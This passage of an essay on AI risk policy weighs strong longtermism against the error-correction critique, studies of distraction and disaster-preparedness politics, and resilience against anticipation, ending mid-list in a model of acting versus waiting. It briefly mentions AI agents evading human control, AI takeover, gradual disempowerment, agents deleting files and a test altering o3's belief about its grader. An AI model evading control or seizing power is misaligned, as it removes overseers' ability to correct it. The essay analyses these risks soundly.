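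A 1% risk adds up more slowly than this when it reflects doubt about a single fact. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new technology is perfectly safe and a 10% chance that every use carries a 10% risk. The first use has a 1% risk, as before, but the chance of surviving 100 uses is about 90% rather than 37%. After a few dozen safe uses, people can be fairly sure that the technology is safe. This inference works when each use is much like the last, as with bottles of water from the same factory. Each new system in a series of increasingly capable AI systems could bring back some of the doubt.

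## Whether putting present problems first protects or weakens correction

If each new system can bring back old doubts, people may want to spend more effort now on distant dangers. Some critics think this would make them worse at correcting mistakes, because it would move effort from problems they can see to problems they can only guess at. However, institutions that deal only with today's complaints may become less able to notice rare and slow failures.

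### The critique of strong longtermism

The critics' target is strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in judging our most important choices today. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define it more exactly as the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They take the far future to start about 100 years from now, and the decisions they have in mind are how a society or a person should spend money and which career a person should choose.

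The case for strong longtermism depends on multiplying a small change in risk by a vast number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that insecticide-treated bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000. An earlier draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* imagines a donor called Shivani, whose $10,000 could save two or three people this way. The draft assumes that there will be a quadrillion future people and that a billion dollars of well-chosen grants could cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. Shivani's $10,000 would then save an expected 100,000 lives. To prefer the nets, she would have to believe that the billion dollars would cut the risk by less than one in four billion, and she could not test that belief by experiment.

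Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who host a podcast together, object to this kind of reasoning. In *Against longtermism* (2020), Masrani warns that people could use it to take money from any charitable cause by changing the numbers. Chugg and Masrani also make a broader argument about error correction, which has four premises:

1. People make progress by solving problems and then correcting the new problems that their solutions create.
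2. Correction depends on feedback, and only near-term effects provide it.
3. Attention is zero-sum, so any attention to the far future comes at the expense of present problems.
4. Future problems depend on knowledge that nobody has discovered yet, so nobody can identify them now.

If all four hold, focusing on the far future moves effort from problems people can learn from to guesses they cannot correct.

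The argument draws on the work of the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought knowledge grows through guesses and criticism. He wanted governments to remove known evils instead of pursuing an ideal society, and he dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) to victims of the fascist and communist belief in laws of historical destiny. The physicist David Deutsch developed Popper's ideas in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that problems are inevitable but people can solve them with the right knowledge, so they should above all avoid destroying the means of correcting mistakes.

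Few longtermists would dispute the first premise. Chugg points out that better painkillers led to an epidemic of opioid addiction, and that nobody before the industrial revolution could have foreseen the need for an eight-hour working day. But the premise doesn't favor present problems over future ones. Human extinction would destroy the means of correcting mistakes more thoroughly than anything else could, so someone who accepts Deutsch's rule has a strong reason to prevent extinction, even without counting the quadrillion people who might live in the future.

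### Problems that depend on new knowledge

Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. If people could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow, they would already have made the discovery. A doctor in 1900, for example, could not have planned for bacteria that resist antibiotics, because nobody had discovered antibiotics.

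Popper made an exception for conditional predictions, which say what will happen if certain conditions hold. Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a similar idea to defend longtermism. He argued that climate scientists make useful forecasts for 2100, and that predicting the effects of AI is harder but not a different kind of task.

Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, while forecasts about AI rest on trends. Physical laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's comet will return in 2061. Trends stop, just as a child who grows a foot in one year will not keep growing at that rate.

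This distinction is useful, but it does not separate climate from AI as neatly as Masrani suggests. Physical laws help scientists calculate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet. But how much people will emit depends partly on technologies that nobody has invented, so climate scientists make a separate forecast for each possible emissions path. Researchers can test conditional claims about AI too, as they did when they changed what o3 believed about its grader. The results are much less reliable than a physical law, and they don't show when a more dangerous system will arrive. A trend is also a weak guide to that date, but it can mislead in either direction. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

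Physical laws make some distant risks predictable. Astronomers can calculate the path of a large asteroid decades ahead, and physicists know how long nuclear waste will stay radioactive. These dangers exist regardless of what people learn later, although new knowledge may change what people can do about them.

Popper's argument also gives no reason to expect a solution in time. If nobody can foresee what scientists will discover, we can't count on them to find a defence against a new weapon before they discover the weapon itself.

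Chugg would keep working to prevent nuclear war and pandemics because he considers them existing problems. Yet no two countries have ever fought a nuclear war with each other, so nobody has seen how one would unfold or how well the plans for limiting it would work. Preventing one is still reasonable to work on because the weapons exist and people understand what they would do. By that standard, the disagreement about AI is mainly over how well anyone understands how it could cause a catastrophe, which a general rule against thinking about the future does not settle.

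### Feedback on distant goals

Nobody alive today will see how a policy affects the year 3000, but longtermists mostly try to influence the far future through much nearer events, such as whether a catastrophe wipes out humanity this century. MichaelA (2021) makes this point in a blog post replying to Masrani, *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*.

Work of this kind can produce some feedback. Since the 1990s, astronomers have searched for near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and they have probably found more than 90% of them. They can check this estimate without waiting for an impact. If a new telescope picks up 100 large asteroids and 95 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete, as long as the new telescope does not miss the same asteroids as the old ones.

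Other work has no such check. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a later and milder critique, compares two grants. One would pay legal scholars to draft a model treaty that might help prevent a catastrophic conflict over space settlement. The other would pay for medicine to prevent seasonal malaria in Nigeria. Doctors can count malaria cases, but the scholars may never learn whether their treaty helped.

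A donor who multiplies a best guess for each step may still choose the treaty, because the number of future people outweighs almost any doubt about the scholars' influence. The critique's preferred approach is what Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in effective altruism, calls "cluster thinking". The donor looks at the decision from several angles, such as the evidence, the organisation's track record and the expected value, and lets no single one decide, however large the number it produces. The choice of method matters because strong longtermism can justify almost any sacrifice. By the critique's calculation, if there were 10²⁴ future people, it would be worth giving away the entire annual output of the United States to cut the risk of extinction by about one in 200 trillion.

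Longtermists reply that they need not ignore the present. Greaves and MacAskill describe their claims as comparative and say they don't think the available near-term benefits are small. In an earlier draft, quoted by Chugg, they said that people can often ignore the first 100 or even 1,000 years when first evaluating an action. They dropped this sentence from the introduction of the 2021 version, but still say that people can identify the near-best options by focusing first on far-future effects.

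The reply is correct, but it answers only part of the objection. A person who cares about the present mainly as a means to a better future may accept great harm now. David Manheim, commenting on MichaelA's post, gives the example of twentieth-century economic planners who damaged communities and livelihoods because of mistaken claims about long-term growth. Those planners could at least have checked their forecasts against the results after ten or twenty years, but if the promised benefit is centuries away, nobody can ever show the planner that the sacrifice was a mistake.

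How serious this is depends on how many choices longtermism is meant to govern. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version, which concerns a small set of risks and choices, though they don't say which version is more plausible. Many critics have in mind an expansive version, in which concern for the far future determines nearly every choice, even after society has invested heavily in it. Chugg and Masrani's argument is much stronger against the expansive version, because a society that spends a small part of its budget on a few well-understood risks can still correct its mistakes everywhere else.

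Much of this spending can be justified without longtermism, as the writers Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias have argued. If a project costing $32 million cuts the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive today by one in a million, it saves 8,000 of them on average, as many as $32 million spent on bednets would. The donor still has to judge whether one in a million is realistic, but does not have to guess how many people will live in the next billion years.

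### Does concern about one danger reduce concern about another?

Critics of warnings about AI often assume that attention to one risk takes attention away from others. Price discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords similarly said exaggerated fears about human extinction must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

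Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked about several possible outcomes, including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years and how much they would matter.

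The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, readers of the headlines rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. That result makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. People also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

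*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as proof that the distraction claim is false. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes says more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems. Her caution is justified, because the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, while public debate goes on for years. Participants could also give every danger a high score, whereas a parliamentary committee that can hold ten hearings a year has only seven left for everything else if it holds three on extinction.

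Public budgets show this kind of competition. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American federal spending on preparing for floods, earthquakes and other natural disasters fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. They attribute the fall to a shift towards terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. If we include grants to fire departments, most of which were related to terrorism, spending rose to $3.55 a person. The attacks seem to have increased total spending on preparedness while reducing the part meant for natural disasters.

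People can worry about two dangers at once, but the same dollar or hour of official time cannot go to both. In this case, money moved from rare natural disasters to a danger that had just killed thousands of people. Chugg and Masrani would expect this competition for resources, but here the more distant problem lost funding.

Warnings about extinction may not attract lasting support either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that extinction warnings have not led to sustained public action, and that people are more concerned by messages about closer harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. Campaigners might therefore win more support for regulating AI by talking about present harms, although the resulting rules might do little about extinction.

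### What complaints leave out

The case against putting present problems first also has four premises:

1. Institutions learn about the dangers they pay attention to.
2. Rare and slow dangers produce few complaints before the harm is done, so an agenda built from complaints leaves them out.
3. Monitoring and skills that nobody uses decay.
4. Successful prevention leaves little to see, so it looks like waste and loses support.

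If these hold, an institution that responds only to present complaints will gradually lose the ability to correct rare and slow failures.

The hole in the ozone layer illustrates the first two premises. Nobody complained about it, because nobody could see or feel it. The British Antarctic Survey discovered it because its scientists had been measuring ozone in Antarctica since the 1950s, even though they found nothing alarming for many years. Institutions can also learn about dangers they were not looking for, as Lovelock's measurements of CFCs showed. But someone still had to be taking measurements, and a government that paid only for work on current complaints would have had little reason to fund either project.

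Skills decay partly because people leave. If a tenth of an agency's staff leave each year, only about one in eight of those who handled an emergency will still be there twenty years later. Supplies also run down. During the 2009 flu pandemic, American officials drew heavily on the national stockpile of protective masks, and the government had not fully replaced them when COVID arrived in 2020. Regular practice can maintain skills, but someone has to keep paying for it. Airline pilots, for example, practise for engine failures that most of them will never experience.

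The fourth premise is often called the preparedness paradox. The better a precaution works, the less damage people see, and the easier it is to believe it was unnecessary. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting computers that stored only the last two digits of the year and might have read 2000 as 1900. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. They had some evidence, because countries that had done much less also had few problems.

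The paradox makes useful precautions hard to defend, but it can also make useless ones hard to challenge, since nothing goes wrong in either case. Engineers could check whether the computer fixes were needed by setting the clock forward on an uncorrected computer and seeing whether it failed. Without a test like this, a year without failures is poor evidence that the precautions were either useful or useless.

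### How voters treat prevention

Voters also find it hard to reward prevention. A flood wall built for a once-in-fifty-years flood has about an 8% chance of facing one during a four-year presidential term. The president who pays for it will probably have left office before anyone knows whether it works.

Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in about 3,000 American counties, over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They followed the same counties over time to allow for lasting differences between them. Where the government raised disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness brought no detectable gain.

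Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. The $15 estimate is an average for past projects, so the next dollar would prevent less damage if officials chose the most urgent projects first.

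Voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for farmers who had lost crops. They gave no detectable reward for relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris. Most preparedness spending also produces shared benefits, which may partly explain why voters reward it less than relief, so these results do not show that voters dislike prevention.

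*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. The survey also described governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. A smaller survey in 2023 again found that most people put prevention first, so the result was not simply a reaction to COVID.

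People may be more generous in a survey than at the polls, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at actual votes. They found eleven state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. The sample is small, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster, when support was probably higher than usual.

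Both studies could be right. The survey told people what each governor had done, and a referendum puts the project on the ballot. But in an ordinary election, few voters know how much the president spent on flood defences. Gilens and colleagues think this lack of information is a more likely explanation than indifference. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicise their work on prevention, so voters don't hear about it.

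Living through a disaster doesn't seem to make people favor spending more on preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave preparedness 48%. People affected by a disaster gave it about the same share as everyone else, whether the researchers used people's own reports or local damage records. Participants who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more on average. Flood victims know how much damage the flood did, but not how much of it a better flood wall would have prevented, which they need to know to judge what preparedness is worth.

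The fourth premise is therefore right that successful prevention is hard to see, but it overstates how inevitable the loss of support is. Many voters will back prevention when someone shows them what it does.

### Present work that also prepares for distant risks

Work on a present problem also helps with distant ones if it leaves behind something people can use again, such as trained investigators, a reliable measurement or the power to stop a product. Networks of laboratories that track seasonal flu help people every winter, and many countries used them to track the new virus during the COVID pandemic.

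Disaster relief has much less lasting benefit. Healy and Malhotra found that it had no detectable effect on later damage. A payment to a farmer who has lost a crop may be justified, but it won't make the next flood less destructive. Bednets save lives now, which is reason enough to buy them, but they do nothing to stop a new virus.

In AI, incident reporting is one of the better examples of work on present problems that also helps with later ones. An office that collects reports of chatbots giving dangerous medical advice needs staff who can trace a failure to its cause, contacts at each company and a quick way to warn other users. It would need all of these if AI agents began to evade human control. But a filter that stops a chatbot from using offensive words may solve that problem without making anyone better at finding others.

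An audit of a hiring program for racial bias can establish that outsiders have a right to inspect AI systems, which would be valuable later. But the auditors' main method, comparing the program's decisions about large groups of applicants, would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million uses.

Even a good reporting system will miss slow harms if it relies on complaints. Recording exposures as well as injuries can help. If doctors in the 1950s had kept a central register of the women who took DES, researchers could have followed their daughters from birth. A register of which version of a companion chatbot people used, and for how long, could let researchers follow those users in the same way. It would cost money and raise serious privacy questions, and for years it might produce nothing of interest.

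Someone also has to protect that work when complaints pile up. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023), Schmidt and Barrett suggest that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Governments can act on a modest version of this idea without accepting strong longtermism. They could reserve a small, fixed part of a safety agency's budget for dangers that nobody has complained about, and leave the rest for present problems.

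The agency would still need feedback on that part of its work. It could get this by planting invented incidents among the real reports, much as airport security staff test their colleagues with fake weapons. If its staff catch 12 out of 20, the agency learns something about its readiness for a failure that has not happened, and can try to improve.

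## Anticipation and resilience as safety strategies

An agency that sets money aside for dangers nobody has complained about can spend it on anticipation or resilience. Anticipation means predicting a specific harm and preventing it, as a town does when it builds a flood wall. Resilience is the capacity to absorb and recover from harms, including those nobody predicted. A town can build resilience with a good hospital, trained rescue crews and savings, which would help after almost any disaster.

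### Wildavsky's case for resilience

On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote to the editor of *American Scientist*. In the letter, *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) stood by his argument in an earlier article there that trying to avoid all risk was the greatest risk of all, even though the accident seemed to prove him wrong.

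He argued that people learn by finding out what fails, and that the first version of anything is rarely reliable. If inventors had to prove, before building a steam engine, that it would never hurt anyone, nobody would build the first one, and later engineers would have nothing to improve. Forbidding errors therefore blocks the process that makes machines safer.

Wildavsky also pointed out that people can imagine endlessly more harms than have happened. Regulators face this problem with chemicals. American companies were selling more than 60,000 of them in the 1980s, and Morone and Woodhouse cite a group of risk assessors who feared that even collecting the data to decide which chemicals to examine first might overwhelm the system.

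Suppose a city's planners can think of 1,000 kinds of accident, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in the next ten years, and each would do £300 million of damage. On average, one will happen. If it costs £1 million to prevent each kind, preventing them all costs £1 billion, more than three times the damage avoided. A £100 million rescue service that halves the damage from any accident is better value. It saves £150 million on average, and the planners don't have to predict which accident will happen.

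The calculation changes if one of the accidents would do £10 billion of damage that no rescue service could reduce. Preventing that accident costs £1 million and saves £10 million on average, but the planners have to know which accident it is. In an article on risk for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is and what would prevent it. Resilience requires much less foresight, but also large reserves of wealth, knowledge and organisational skill that people can apply to whatever problem arises.

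The Econlib article argues that richer societies are safer for this reason. It cites an estimate that a 15% rise in income would protect a 45-year-old factory worker about as well as removing every hazard from his workplace. That probably overstates the effect of a pay rise, because people with higher incomes also differ from others in education and habits. The economist Victor Fuchs found in the 1970s that people in Nevada died younger than people in neighbouring Utah, although Nevada was richer.

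Too much anticipation can also make everyone vulnerable to the same surprise. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky warned that the cost of guarding against every danger would drive out small producers and leave a few large organisations that all respond in the same way, and so would all make the same mistakes. He wanted a country to get its energy from several sources, and wrote that he would limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate.

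Forbidding a new technology also leaves people with the dangers of the old one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed some of its reactors early and replaced part of their output by burning more fossil fuel. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The figure depends on a model of which power stations would have run without the closures, but it supports Wildavsky's point that refusing one risk usually means accepting another.

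Nichols and Wildavsky argue in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each new safety device in a nuclear plant interacts with other equipment, sometimes in ways that create new dangers. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Wildavsky wrote in the letter that the choice between anticipation and resilience is "not so much one or the other but the balance between them", and that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's ability to respond. He would guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, he likewise accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but holds that resilience is usually better.

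A year before the letter, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had considered a world in which the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that people in that situation would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Wildavsky therefore did not object in principle to trying to prevent such disasters, but he thought few dangers were of this kind.

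### Goodin's objection

In *No Moral Nukes* (1980), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that trial and error is appropriate only under "very special conditions". People must have good reason to expect that errors will be small, and they must be able to recognise and correct them at once. These conditions overlap with those that the orchards met for learning from failure. Goodin held that nuclear power met neither of his conditions. A reactor accident can be small or very large, and radiation can cause cancers that appear long after a country has built the rest of its reactors.

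The Three Mile Island accident did fairly little harm to public health. According to Morone and Woodhouse, people living within fifty miles received an average dose below 1% of the natural radiation they absorb in a year. American power companies learned from the accident and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share what went wrong.

The Chernobyl accident in 1986 fits Goodin's warning much better. An explosion at the Soviet plant killed about thirty workers and firefighters within months, and about four years later thyroid cancer began to rise among children who had drunk contaminated milk. Tests at a similar plant in Lithuania had offered an earlier and less harmful chance to learn. In 1983, they revealed the flaw in the control rods that later helped to cause the explosion, but nobody fixed it.

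After Chernobyl, engineers modified the other reactors of that design, and several ran for decades more. Goodin was right that nuclear errors can be large and slow to show, which makes trial and error a terrible way to find them, but people could still learn from the accident and correct the design. His objection is strongest where an error would leave nobody able to correct it.

### Trials without errors

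Some organisations have to keep working but cannot risk making their worst errors in order to learn from them. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described several in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), based on field studies in which a team from Berkeley watched American air traffic controllers and the crews of Navy aircraft carriers. They wrote that these organisations seek trials without errors, "lest the next error be the last trial". Researchers now call them high-reliability organisations.

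At busy times, an aircraft carrier lands a plane about once a minute on a moving deck crowded with other aircraft, fuel and weapons. Much of the crew is barely out of school and will leave within a few years. La Porte and Consolini found that the crew follows orders by rank in quiet periods. When the pace rises, whoever knows most about the immediate problem makes the decisions, and a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing.

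The crews also reward people for admitting mistakes. In one often-told case, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. Officers diverted the planes in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool. The next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony.

High-reliability organisations make plenty of errors, but they try to make them where they do little harm. Navy pilots practise on a runway ashore with a carrier deck marked out on it, and an officer grades every landing at sea so that a slightly low approach gets attention before it becomes a crash. Carrier crews thus use Wildavsky's trial and error to achieve something close to La Porte and Consolini's trials without errors, which weakens the contrast between the two.

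Their reliability also took a long time to build, and many people died in the meantime. The US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in accidents in 1954, and 39 in 1996. They flew less in 1996, but serious accidents per flying hour had also fallen by more than 90%. Between those years, the Navy introduced angled decks, standard procedures and specialised training squadrons. Air traffic control has a similar history. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later Congress created a new federal agency to control the country's airspace.

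The sociologist John Downer argues that aviation engineers' way of managing reliability is highly specific to their field. Manufacturers change jetliners slowly, and thousands of similar aircraft fly for decades, so the evidence from one generation applies fairly well to the next. Few nuclear reactors share a design, and their engineers have far fewer accidents to study. AI developers have plenty of users but replace their models every few months, and a new model may behave quite differently from the last. Developers can adopt the aircraft carrier crew's habit of rewarding people who report mistakes, but they have no way to gain forty years of experience with much the same equipment.

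A good safety record can also be due to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American organisations that controlled nuclear weapons. They had many of the features of high-reliability organisations and had never had an accidental nuclear war, but Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba because someone had been running a test tape that simulated one. Nobody retaliated, but the false warning came from a backup system intended to make the warning network more reliable.

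### The resilience case for AI

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They propose resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, together with research to reduce uncertainty. They argue that drastic measures against a superintelligence would do a lot of harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

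Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on AI being adopted slowly enough for people to find errors. A new AI method has no effect on the economy until companies build products with it and workers change how they do their jobs, and safety concerns slow this down further. Self-driving cars needed more than twenty years of development because companies had to prove each improvement on a small scale before putting more cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Errors like this make hospitals cautious about new tools, which gives people time to find other errors.

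To reduce catastrophic misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, but an email filter can block the message in either case. Defenders can use AI to find security flaws before criminals do, and better public health systems would help against an engineered virus as well as a natural one. Narayanan and Kapoor also want incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

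They oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems. Wildavsky made the same complaint about large organisations in 1979.

A defence can work even if nobody predicted what would go wrong. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in a "flash crash" that automated trading probably made worse. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast. A circuit breaker works whether the cause is a faulty program, a typing error or something nobody has thought of.

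In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would keep spreading slowly in areas where mistakes have serious consequences. This was harder to defend by December 2026. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) concludes that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that its adoption is advancing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. If this is right, operators of essential services may have less time to learn from small failures than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed.

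Slow adoption does not protect against attackers. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay in the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter, accepts that someone who wants to cause harm does not need to redesign an organisation first. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws and an AI tool can find 90 of them. Attackers who get the tool first can exploit all 90, but they will find nothing with it if defenders have already used it to find and fix those flaws.

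### The reply from the AI Futures Project

Narayanan and Kapoor called a catastrophe from misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that people do not know whether the true risk is above zero and that research might settle the question. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster change, objected to giving a whole class of risks lower priority because they are speculative in this sense. It also rejected the idea that people should generally wait until a risk is immediate before preparing for it.

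The objection to the label is sound, because "speculative" describes how much people know, not how large the danger is. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be zero or 20% should put it at 10%, which would be enormous for a disaster that could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research may show which figure is right, and that a drastic policy adopted in the meantime could do needless damage. That is a good reply if the research settles the question before the danger arrives. The two sides expect to have very different amounts of time, which explains much of their disagreement about policy.

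In November 2025, members of both groups published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a list of points they agreed on. They agreed that nobody had solved the alignment problem, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments needed to get better at tracking the industry. They also agreed that an AI able to do almost everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The resilience position therefore depends partly on a forecast that such an AI will not arrive soon, and its supporters have acknowledged that an early arrival would count against it.

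*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) shifted this position slightly. It announced a research organisation that will study, among other things, the prospects for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The 2025 essay had dismissed the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. Kapoor and colleagues still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the speed of AI's effects. They now describe their approach as a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment, and say that resilience must become central because it is the most neglected part. Resilience in this sense is compatible with trying to prevent the worst failures, as it was for Wildavsky.

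### Harms that resilience can absorb

Resilience has become a fashionable word in AI. According to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to help society cope with AI, but the more than 50 experts who contributed to the article could not agree on a definition of resilience. A backup team may mean restoring files that an AI agent has deleted, while an infrastructure team may mean being able to switch models when one stops working. A useful definition has to specify which harm people expect to recover from.

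People recover most easily from harm that stays in one place, because others can help. Suppose that twenty hospitals each have room for 10% more patients than usual. If one has to close because its AI system fails, the other nineteen have almost twice the space they need for its patients. If two close, the remaining eighteen fall slightly short. If all twenty use the same system and it fails everywhere on the same day, none of them can take in another's patients, even though each hospital may have made a sensible choice when it bought the system.

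Recovery also has to begin in time. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment noticed the same afternoon, but a country that discovers a slow harm after twenty years can only treat the people already ill. Societies survived asbestos and industries switched to other materials, but the workers with mesothelioma did not recover. A strategy can look resilient at the level of a government or an economy while some people suffer irreparable losses.

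Some failures would destroy the capacity to recover. A successful AI takeover would do this suddenly, and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would do it slowly. Emergency plans cannot help if the people who would carry them out are dead or no longer in charge. Resilience can still help earlier, by making a takeover attempt more likely to fail while people can respond, but a defence that has to work before the damage is done is a form of prevention.

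### Preparing to recover

*Resilience vs. Anticipation*, an essay in Reason that applies Wildavsky's distinction to Boston and Silicon Valley, uses earthquakes to explain the appeal of resilience. It argues that because nobody can predict when an earthquake will strike, people can only develop general skills and resources for coping. But Californians know roughly where the faults are and how buildings collapse, and their building codes require walls that can withstand shaking. Houses have to be strengthened before an earthquake, so a city's resilience depends on what its engineers anticipated years earlier.

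The safety researcher David Woods similarly argues in *Resilience and the Ability to Anticipate* that a resilient organisation has to keep checking whether its capacity to adapt will be enough for future demands. A hospital with ten spare intensive care beds may cope every winter for years. If managers notice that the number of patients is growing, they can add beds before the winter in which ten are too few, even if they don't know which disease will fill them.

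The COVID pandemic shows how the two strategies work together. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain and the United States authorised vaccines that December. Researchers could adapt the technology behind the first of these vaccines to a new virus by changing the vaccine's genetic instructions. They also knew which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape, because they had studied related coronaviruses in case another one caused an outbreak. Countries still recorded almost two million deaths before the end of the year. Resilience let the world recover from a disease that nobody had predicted exactly, but better anticipation might have prevented some of those deaths.

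Resilience requires preparation, unlike waiting to see what happens. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) recommends resilience as the central goal of AI policy and contrasts it with a wait-and-see approach, which it argues has not strengthened society against a technology whose effects could vary so widely. Someone has to pay for backup systems, trained staff and spare capacity while nothing is going wrong, and officials have to choose what to back up and how much spare capacity to keep. These decisions require forecasts, though less precise ones than a plan to prevent one particular disaster would.

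Resilience measures also face the political problem that Healy and Malhotra found with disaster preparedness, which won presidents no detectable votes. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. It blames this partly on a slow federal government and partly on rules for AI companies being easier to justify than changes to society at large. Its essay warns that unless policymakers invest heavily in resilience, events may force them into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

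## When to act before the evidence arrives

Flood walls and spare hospital beds cost money before any flood or epidemic arrives. People can often save that money by waiting for a warning before they act. This works if the warning is likely to come in time, but it is a bad gamble if the harm would be enormous and the warning may never come.

### A model of acting and waiting

Suppose that a water company has started laying pipes made of a new plastic. Some chemists suspect that the plastic slowly releases a poison, but nobody has found any in the water. The company can replace the pipes now or wait for better evidence. The choice depends on five quantities:

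- p, the chance that the hazard is real;
- L, the loss if it is real and nobody stops it;
- c, the cost of fully effective precaution now;
- k, the cost of the same precaution later;
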